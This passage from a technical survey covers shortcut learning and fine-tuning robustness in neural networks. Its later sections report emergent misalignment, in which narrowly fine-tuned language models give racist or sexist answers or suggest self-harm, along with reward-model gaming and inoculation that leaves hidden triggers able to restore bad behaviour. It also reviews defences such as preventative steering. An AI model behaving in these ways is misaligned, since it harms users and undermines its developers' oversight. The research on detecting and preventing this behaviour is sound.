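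This drop from 1.63 to 0.92 fits the definition of starvation in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), where one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights, when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. The definition concerns the end of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that *Gradient Starvation* doesn't explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training.

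### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues propose replacing the weight penalty with a penalty on the squared score, a method they call spectral decoupling:

loss for one image = log(1 + e^(−yf)) + (λ/2) · f²

Under the weight penalty, colour had an unfair advantage. Its readings are three times as large as the digit's, so it can make the same contribution with a third of the weight, at a ninth of the cost. The new penalty depends only on the total score, which removes this advantage. It also gives every image the same ideal margin m, where the loss stops falling:

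1/(1 + e^m) = λm

With λ = 0.1, m is 1.63. Colour adds to the margin in some images and subtracts from it in others, so the margins can all be equal only if colour contributes nothing.

| Training | Colour's contribution | Digit's contribution | Margin, usual colour | Margin, reversed colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | 1.84 | 0.92 | 2.76 | −0.92 |
| Spectral decoupling | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

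This works only because some training images have the reversed colour. If colour agreed with the label in every image, the penalty would determine the sum of the colour and digit contributions but not the size of each. Gradient descent from zero would give colour 1.47 and the digit 0.16, and the classifier would still fail on reversed colours.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of shift. On CIFAR-10 images with small changes designed to fool the network, it raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7%, with almost no effect on accuracy for unaltered images. On Colored MNIST, where the test domain reverses the usual link between colour and label, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Invariant risk minimisation reaches about the same accuracy but needs domain labels.

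On coloured images with no digit, the network scored 9.4%, the same as the plain network and far below chance, so colour still determined its answer. But it was less confident in predictions based on colour, so the digit outweighed colour when both were present.

The penalty alone doesn't explain the Colored MNIST result. In training images where digit and colour point to different labels, colour matches the given label 65% of the time. A network given only these two features therefore minimises the penalised loss by following colour in those images, whatever λ is. The improvement must depend on something else, such as the stopping point or the limits of the network. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test domain, and treat the result only as a sign that the penalty can influence which features a network learns.

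On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The penalty in this test was (λ/2)(f − γ)², with λ and γ tuned separately for each hair colour. Setting a different target score γ for each class can also make the network predict the rarer class, blond, more often. Blond men are the smallest group, so some of the gain may come from more frequent blond predictions and not from decoupling.

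### Rich feature construction

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, make the encoder learn several sets of features before applying an invariance penalty. On Colored MNIST, all nine penalty methods they tried failed when trained from random starting weights. Six drifted back towards colour when started from a network that used only the digit.

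Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and divide the training images into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network from scratch to minimise the average loss on whichever of these two groups has the higher loss.
3. If more rounds are wanted, divide the images again by the second network's errors, and train another network on all the groups so far.
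4. Train a single encoder with one linear head per network, so that each head reproduces the predictions of one network.

Suppose the first network trained on Colored MNIST uses only colour. It classifies the images where colour agrees with the label correctly (the first group) and the rest incorrectly (the second group). If the second network also relied on colour, it would misclassify every image in the second group, whereas using the digit would give about 25% error in each group. The second network therefore has to learn the digit. After step 4, the combined encoder represents both colour and digit.

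A richer encoder did not solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new head on it in the ordinary way. That head reached 35.6% accuracy in the test domain, while a head trained on the same encoder by invariant risk minimisation reached 69.9%. Both heads had access to the encoder's information about the digit, so the ordinary head had given it the wrong weight.

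The pattern was different on Camelyon17. The table gives mean accuracy at the new hospital over five runs, with standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using labelled images from another hospital outside the training set.

| Encoder | Plain training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained further | 70.2% ± 8.7 | 68.5% ± 6.2 |
| Ordinary, frozen | not run | 70.7% ± 10.0 |
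| Two rounds, trained further | 74.7% ± 4.3 | 75.3% ± 4.8 |
| Two rounds, frozen | 78.6% ± 2.6 | 79.1% ± 2.1 |
| Three rounds, frozen | 73.3% ± 5.3 | 75.5% ± 3.8 |

With the frozen two-round encoder, plain training improved by 8.4 points and varied much less between runs. The invariance penalty added only half a point, so nearly all of the gain came from the encoder. Over five runs, the 8.4-point improvement is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable but not strong evidence. Combining two networks can also make predictions steadier even if both use similar features. A third round made the results worse. The third network reached only 61.8% on its own, and its weaker features were added to the same representation.

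### Last-layer retraining

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that encoders trained in the ordinary way often already contain the useful feature. Their method, deep feature reweighting, freezes such an encoder and replaces the head with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

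For Waterbirds and CelebA, they took this set from the validation data. They kept every image from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. They repeated the sampling ten times and averaged the weights of the resulting heads. The method therefore needs group labels only for the validation images.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
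|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| New head on balanced data | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Retraining only the head did about as well as Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for the training images. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) confirmed on several image and text tasks that plain training gives features about as good as those from specialised methods. Architecture and pretraining made a large difference to feature quality.

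The group balance of the held-out data matters more than retraining itself. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines why retraining reportedly helps even when the held-out data is unbalanced. The networks showed no clear neural collapse within the usual training time, which weakened the initial hypothesis that collapse had biased the original head. Retraining gave no improvement when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data. Methods that seem to work without group labels, such as one that gives more weight to images that are hard for the network to classify, balance the groups indirectly.

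In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested the same idea on new domains. They fine-tuned networks on DomainBed's training domains, froze the encoders, and trained new heads on labelled images from both the training and test domains. They then evaluated the heads on other images from the test domain. These heads did about 10 to 15 points better than the best existing methods, and usually about as well as networks trained on all the domains from the start, though on a few domains they did about five points worse than those networks.

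This method can't be used for unseen domains because it requires labels from them, but it shows that the encoders made most of the necessary information available. A head trained the same way on the pretrained encoder, before fine-tuning, did not reliably do well, so the result wasn't simply due to the large number of features.

Zhang and colleagues cite their Camelyon17 results against this conclusion, because heads on the frozen ordinary encoder reached only about 70%. But they trained those heads on the original three hospitals, while Rosenfeld and colleagues used labels from the test domain. A good head for the new hospital may exist even if it can't be found using images from the other hospitals. The Camelyon17 results show that the richer encoder makes a good head easier to find, but they don't show that the ordinary encoder lacks the information.

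### Why a head can favour the shortcut

A head can misweight a feature because of the geometry of the representation. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that a weight penalty makes a linear head favour directions with large variance, for the same reason that using colour incurred little penalty in the example above. If a direction has variance μ, the penalty for producing a given variation in the score along it is proportional to 1/μ.

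To fix this, they whiten the frozen representations, rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1. If the representations are also centred, the squared length of the head's weights equals the average squared score. A weight penalty after whitening is therefore the same as the spectral decoupling penalty applied to the head alone.

Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without any group labels. The encoder was the same with and without whitening, so the original head must have given the wrong weights to features that were already there. Heads trained without whitening relied on the directions of largest variance, while those trained with it relied on directions with much less variance.

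An even spectrum helps in this way only if the shortcut has more variance than the useful feature. Whitening gave no significant improvement on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut there is the presence of negation words such as "never". Whitening may have failed to help because this shortcut does not have high variance, or because negation is sometimes needed to get the answer right.

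### Telling a missing feature from a misweighted one

The clearest way to test whether the encoder or the head is at fault is to train a linear probe on the encoder's features, using data where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. If the probe does as well as a whole network trained on such data, the encoder had learned the useful feature and the head weighted it wrongly. If the probe does no better than chance, the feature is missing, at least in a form a linear head can use. If the result is in between, the gap between the probe and the whole network measures how much of the damage is in the encoder.

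Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) ran a version of this test in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained networks on clean images, where the shortcut carried no information about the label, and on skewed images, where it matched the label about 127 times in 128. They used the usual shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA, and added small digits to the corner of CIFAR-10 images. The table shows how much the skew increased ResNet-18's error on clean test images, and how much of that increase disappeared when the head trained on clean data.

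| Dataset and starting weights | Increase in error | Removed by a clean head | Left in the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pretrained | 16.1 points | 10.8 | 5.3 |
| Waterbirds, random | 29.6 points | 19.4 | 10.2 |
| CelebA, pretrained | 13.5 points | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| CelebA, random | 15.1 points | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 21.0 points | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 41.4 points | 30.6 | 10.8 |

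The head's misweighting of features explains most of the damage in every row, but the encoder had also lost useful information. On Waterbirds and CIFAR-10, it lost about twice as much when training started from random weights than from pretrained ones. Pretraining may therefore make last-layer retraining look more widely effective than it is. These heads were also trained on a full-sized clean dataset, so a head trained on a small balanced sample could recover less.

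An encoder is most likely to lack a useful feature when the shortcut is almost perfect and the useful feature is much harder to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on networks without pretraining, using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half contained the useful feature, which was another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the top half always agreed with the label in training, the networks misclassified every image in at least one group with mismatched halves. New heads trained on balanced data could still recover the bottom digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but not the car or truck. When the shortcut agreed with the label 99% or 95% of the time, new heads recovered all three almost as well as possible.

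*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) describes a similar boundary. Each input is a list of d values, each −1 or 1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a few exceptions. The paper proves that if the share of exceptions shrinks fast enough as d grows, a two-layer network's accuracy approaches 100% on the usual examples and 0% on the exceptions. The network suppresses the useful feature even when it has enough data to learn that feature if the shortcut were absent. The proof covers a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out learning the feature later. Preliminary experiments suggest that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns both features, in separate groups of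 neurons.

In one test on natural images, retraining the head was only a partial remedy. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when shape and texture conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head on images with altered textures, which increased the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images increased it to 81.4%. On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retrained heads could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

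Changing the encoder may work even when a new head would solve the problem. Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained heads on skewed images while keeping encoders that had been trained on clean ones. This removed more than 90% of the increase in error in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and pretrained network for which they report results with the nearly perfect shortcut. The heads trained on skewed images did little harm because the clean encoders gave them little access to the shortcut. But training such an encoder required images in which the shortcut predicted nothing, which a designer with only the skewed data would not have.

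## Protecting pretrained representations during fine-tuning

A pretrained encoder often has features that work on data far from any single task. Fine-tuning the encoder for one task can damage those features. For example, plain fine-tuning made CLIP less accurate on the DomainBed datasets. Some methods try to prevent this damage by limiting or redirecting how fine-tuning changes the representations. Developers of language models also use similar methods to stop a model from generalising a bad habit learned from a narrow set of examples.

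### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained network. One trains a new head on the frozen encoder, and the other attaches a randomly initialised head and fine-tunes the encoder and head together. Both used only in-distribution images, whereas the linear probes described earlier had labels from the new distribution. Fine-tuning had higher accuracy in-distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average accuracy over ten out-of-distribution test sets (59.3% against 66.2%).

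*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) attributes the loss of accuracy on new distributions to feature distortion. A randomly initialised head makes large errors at first, which send large gradients into the encoder. These gradients change the encoder's features more for the training images than for images that differ from them. The head adapts to the changed features and misclassifies images whose features are still close to their original values.

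A two-layer linear network shows how this happens. The encoder is a matrix B, the head is a vector v, and the output is vᵀBx. For squared error on one example with input x and answer y, the gradient for the encoder is

−2(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ

Each training step therefore adds a multiple of v xᵀ to B. If an input u is orthogonal to every training input, xᵀu is 0 and Bu never changes. But the head does change, and the model applies the same head to every input, including u.

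Suppose that each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is their sum. The encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies the result by v. Pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the correct head is v = 1. Every training input has x₂ = 0, such as (1,0) with the answer 1, so fine-tuning changes b₁ and v but leaves b₂ at 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² also keeps its starting value, and training stops when v · b₁ = 1.

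| Training | Final b₁ | Final v | Answer for (1,0) | Answer for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, head starts at 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Both, head starts at 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |

Every version fits the training data, but only the first gives the right output for (0,1). Stopping early doesn't help, because v moves from 0 to 0.79, or from 2 to 1.82, and never reaches 1.

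Kumar and colleagues proved a general result for networks of this kind when the test data vary in directions absent from training. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√(OOD error) ≥ s · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here φ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one, and ε how far the pretrained features are from ideal. There are k features, and w is the ideal network written as a single vector of weights. The factor c measures how much the pretrained features respond to directions absent from training, and s how much the test data vary in their least variable direction. With perfect features and a random head, the right-hand side is normally positive, so fine-tuning always has some error, while training the head alone has none. With poor features the bound gives no guarantee, and fine-tuning may well be better. Fine-tuning also does better in-distribution when the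 features are imperfect, because it can alter them to fit the training data.

### Training the head first

If a bad starting head causes the damage, starting with a good one should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues trained the head on the frozen encoder, then fine-tuned the whole network. In the example above, the head then starts at 1 and the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights.

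| Test images | Fine-tuning | Head only | Head first, then both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of six sets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Out-of-distribution, average of ten sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| New kinds of the same animals (e.g. polar bears) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
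| CIFAR-10 to STL, a similar dataset | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to a close copy of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder on only two of the ten shifts, the close copy of CIFAR-10 and a similar copy of ImageNet. This fits the theory, since such copies contain few directions that training missed. The average gap of 6.9 points comes mostly from three test sets, and the median gap was 4.5. The largest gap was on sketches, where fine-tuning was also 4.9 points worse in-distribution, so distortion may not fully explain its poor result there.

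Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the out-of-distribution test data, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on the animal dataset. The average was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for the new kinds of animal, a small difference in the predicted direction. Real photographs of new animals share most of their directions with the training photographs, so their features move too, and the linear argument describes only part of what happens.

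Training the head first reduced the movement to 0.0011 and 0.0009. On average, it also did better than leaving the encoder frozen, so some movement was useful.

### Reward models that can still write

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. To build one, they usually take a pretrained language model and replace the head that predicts the next word with a randomly initialised head that outputs one score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as preferred. If r_c and r_r are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss for a pair is

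L_reward = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The random head creates the conditions for feature distortion.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original word-predicting head alongside the new one. Both heads read the same hidden states, which are the representations inside a language model. The loss of their Generalizable Reward Model is

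(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text, with L_text = −log σ(β · log π)

where π is the probability that the word-predicting head gives to the preferred answer. The hidden states must therefore support text generation as well as scoring. In most experiments α was 0.01 and β was 0.1.

The text term is much weaker than it looks. A typical answer has a tiny probability, say e⁻⁵⁰. The usual language-modelling loss would then be 50, while L_text is 5.007, about a tenth of that. Multiplying by α reduces the term to about a thousandth of the usual loss. Yang and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used the usual loss directly with a weight of 0.001.

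They tested the models on held-out pairs from the training source and on two out-of-distribution sets with different prompts and answers. These sets were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Training pairs | Method | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
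|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen encoder | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text term | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text term | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
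| 400,000 | With text term | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning does better than a frozen encoder in-distribution but worse out-of-distribution. Here, that pattern appears only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 training pairs. With more data, ordinary fine-tuning beats the frozen encoder on every test set. The text term helps at every data size, and it helps more on HHH-Alignment than on pairs from the training source.

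Some of that help may come from learning from the preferred answers rather than from preserving old features. Yang and colleagues tested this by computing the text term on general web pages, papers and books instead. With 400,000 pairs, the results were about the same. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 74.5%, halfway between ordinary fine-tuning and the full method. So in that case, about half of the gain seems to come from preserving the ability to generate text, and the rest from learning from the preferred answers.

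An ensemble that averages the scores of three ordinary reward models reached 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench with 400,000 training pairs, slightly better than the text term on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it was worse on both. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, adding the text term to a 7-billion-parameter model with a linear reward head raised its score from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000 pairs, and from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on a larger dataset scored 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base model and data.

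A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs matters less than what happens when a language model is trained against its scores, because the language model can find answers that score well without being good. Yang and colleagues took the scores of a reward model trained on the whole preference dataset as the true scores, and trained other reward models on 20,000 pairs that it had labelled. Each of these other models then selected the best of up to 405 answers. With the 7-billion-parameter models, the true score of the selected answers rose by about 1.5 with the text term and 0.5 without it. In a separate test on 100 prompts, GPT-4o compared language models trained against the two kinds of reward model, and preferred those whose reward model had the text term in 68% and 73% of cases, depending on the base model. Other reward models address the same problem with an information bottleneck.

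### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause a language model to generalise too much. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the models then gave racist and sexist answers, or suggested self-harm, in reply to questions unrelated to code.

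The size of the effect varies widely. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cite misaligned response rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. In their own tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, the rate was 3.4% when they trained only small added matrices (LoRA) and 0.3% when they trained all the weights. But training on bad medical advice produced a rate of about 22% even when they trained all the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, and mostly in the largest ones.

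One explanation is that the model already represents a misaligned character, and that adopting this character is an easy way to fit the harmful examples. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt computed the difference between the average hidden states for misaligned and aligned answers. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the component along this direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore accounts for some of the behaviour, but not all of it.

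### A penalty on distance in feature space

If harmful training changes the hidden states, an obvious defence is to penalise the change. Kaczér and colleagues tried a penalty called LDIFS, which earlier researchers had designed to stop fine-tuned models from forgetting:

total loss = training loss + λ · ‖x − x₀‖²

Here x contains the model's hidden states at every fifth layer and every word position, and x₀ contains the original model's hidden states for the same text.

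They compared it with four kinds of alternative. A KL penalty limits changes to the model's word probabilities. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be evil during training and removes it afterwards. A third approach mixes in harmless conversations, which make up 5% of the training data. An improved version of this approach picks conversations to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than misaligned models do, and leaves out refusals. Preventative steering adds a vector to the hidden states during training.

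The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four training sets that contained insecure code or bad legal, medical or security advice. Kaczér and colleagues want low values in the first column and high values in the second, because a defence that simply prevents learning would be of little use to a company that sells fine-tuning.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
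|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Harmless data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Harmless data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

The feature-distance penalty did not noticeably reduce misalignment, and raising λ from 0.01 to 1.0 made almost no difference on any of the four datasets. The penalty did not reduce learning in the trained domain either, which suggests that even the largest λ was too weak to hold the hidden states in place. The experiment therefore leaves open whether keeping the hidden states fixed would reduce misalignment. A much stronger penalty might do so, but it might also prevent the model from learning its task.

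We might also expect any penalty of this form to cause problems, because it penalises changes of the same size equally in every direction, although a small change in one direction may affect behaviour far more than a large change in another.

The KL penalty reduced misalignment but stopped the model from learning unfamiliar tasks. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% accuracy on the three versions of this task, while the KL penalty kept accuracy at 0% or 1%. The feature-distance penalty and steering did not have this effect. Using the selected harmless data worked best overall, and this method does not constrain the representations.

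### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. It uses a persona vector, a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a character trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find a persona vector.

1. A language model answers questions under instructions to show the trait, and again under instructions to show its opposite.
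2. A second model acts as judge and keeps only the answers that followed the instructions.
3. The model to be trained reads both sets of answers, and researchers average its hidden states over each set at every layer.
4. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector for that layer.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual choice of layer is the one where adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most. During fine-tuning, the hidden state h at that layer becomes

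h + εv

where v is the persona vector and ε sets the strength. After training, the vector is left out.

Adding a trait's vector v to the hidden state during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose that the trait depends only on the hidden state's component along v, that this component is 0 in the original model, and that a value of 3 fits the harmful data best. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 3. If the added vector supplies 3 during training, the model already fits the data, so training does not push the weights to change this component. If the vector supplies 5, training changes the weights to produce −2, and without the vector the finished model shows less of the trait than the original.

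By the same arithmetic, subtracting the vector during training makes the trait worse afterwards. If the vector subtracts 2, the weights learn to produce 5 to compensate, and they still produce 5 once the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt saw this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Steering away from the misaligned direction during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%.

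Concept ablation fine-tuning avoids this problem by removing the hidden states' components along the unwanted directions during training. Those components are then 0 whatever the weights produce, so the weights receive no gradient along those directions. Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work in which the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

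Grant and colleagues measured the gradients directly. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers, the gradient pushed the hidden state further along the evil vector. Adding the vector reversed the push. They found the same reversal for five other traits, including sycophancy and talking like a pirate, and for evil in three other models.

On moderately evil data, the defence reduced the model's evil score (0 to 100, assigned by another model) from 34.3 to 1.3. On strongly evil data, it reduced the score from 91.7 to 33.3. With a random vector of the same length, the score stayed at 98% of its undefended value, and with a sycophancy vector it stayed at 95%, so the vector's direction matters. But the reversed gradient explains only part of the effect. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient along the evil vector, steering became less effective but still worked, and across traits the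 size of the gradient shift did not predict how well the defence worked.

### What steering costs

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi tested how preventative steering affects useful learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts that were too recent for it to have learned already. Learning new facts can make a model more likely to hallucinate, so they added the hallucination vector during training.

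| Method | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| No training | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Vector added during training | 79% |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% |

The last two rows use the steering strengths needed to return hallucination to its original level. Adding the vector during training had no noticeable effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, whereas subtracting it afterwards lowered the score. Adding it during training was therefore much better, but it still lowered the score on the task the training was meant to teach by 14 points.

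Steering can interfere more with useful learning when the useful and harmful traits appear in the same examples. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil training answers entirely in capital letters, a harmless habit unrelated to evil. Without a defence, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals and its evil score was 91.9. Steering at the usual strength reduced these to 50.8% and 37.5. Stronger steering removed nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

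Steering can also block the narrow task itself. In the 32-billion-parameter model that Kaczér and colleagues tested, it reduced bad medical answers from 64.3% to 3.2%, but insecure code only from 56.7% to 46.3%, probably because bad medical advice expresses the evil trait openly and insecure code does not. Blocking the task is useful if nobody wants the bad advice, but it means that steering does not separate a narrow behaviour from a broad one when both use the same direction.

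Preventative steering worked less well in a later test on different traits. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait to 89–100%. At the strongest setting they tried, steering reduced sycophancy to 28–76%, depending on the model, and hallucination only to 70–95%. MMLU scores changed little. The weaker effect may be partly because they steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

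Refusal rates for harmful requests changed much more than MMLU scores. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with such requests, steering with the hallucination vector lowered compliance from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Tang and colleagues think that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering mostly reversed this. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, it left HarmBench compliance at 48% but raised compliance with unsafe prompts in another test from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise, but the largest are unlikely to be. Evidently, a vector chosen for one trait can affect others that the usual checks don't cover.

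*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared the main defences in nine experiments, each with a desired and an undesired trait in the same training data. For example, one dataset contained reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was to train a model that spoke French but was not misaligned. Averaged over all nine experiments, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best compromises among existing methods between learning the desired trait and avoiding the undesired one, ahead of concept ablation and a KL penalty. The paper's own method replaces the fixed vector used in preventative steering with added weights that are trained to produce the undesired trait, attached during fine-tuning and then discarded. This method did better still on average, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish by how much.

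Steering has so far failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for answers it has written itself. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Without steering, this raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38.3%, probably because the vector spoils the answers the model learns from. With inoculation prompting instead, accuracy reached 91.0%. Riché and colleagues cite a report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a company's own reinforcement learning. They also found that, after inoculation, prompts that resemble the discarded instruction, or even negate it, can act as hidden triggers that bring the bad behaviour back.

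## Giving each factor its own variable

In many of the failures described so far, a head relied on the wrong property, such as a digit's colour instead of its shape. A disentangled representation encodes each factor in a separate variable, so a head could use the shape variable and ignore the colour one. This should also help with combinatorial generalisation, because a new combination such as a blue circle would consist of a familiar colour value and a familiar shape value. Networks can learn such representations, at least for simple images, but in most tests this has done little to improve generalisation to new combinations.

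### How a variational autoencoder learns a representation

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of variables, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the variables before decoding them. One training step works as follows.

1. For each variable j, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j.
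2. The network draws a value z_j = μ_j + σ_j · ε_j, where ε_j is random noise from a standard bell curve.
3. The decoder reconstructs the image from these values.
4. Both networks' weights move to reduce the loss:

reconstruction error + β · Σ ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

The sum penalises the difference between each variable's distribution and a standard bell curve. A variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it carries no information. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 add 3.8 to the sum. Using a variable is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

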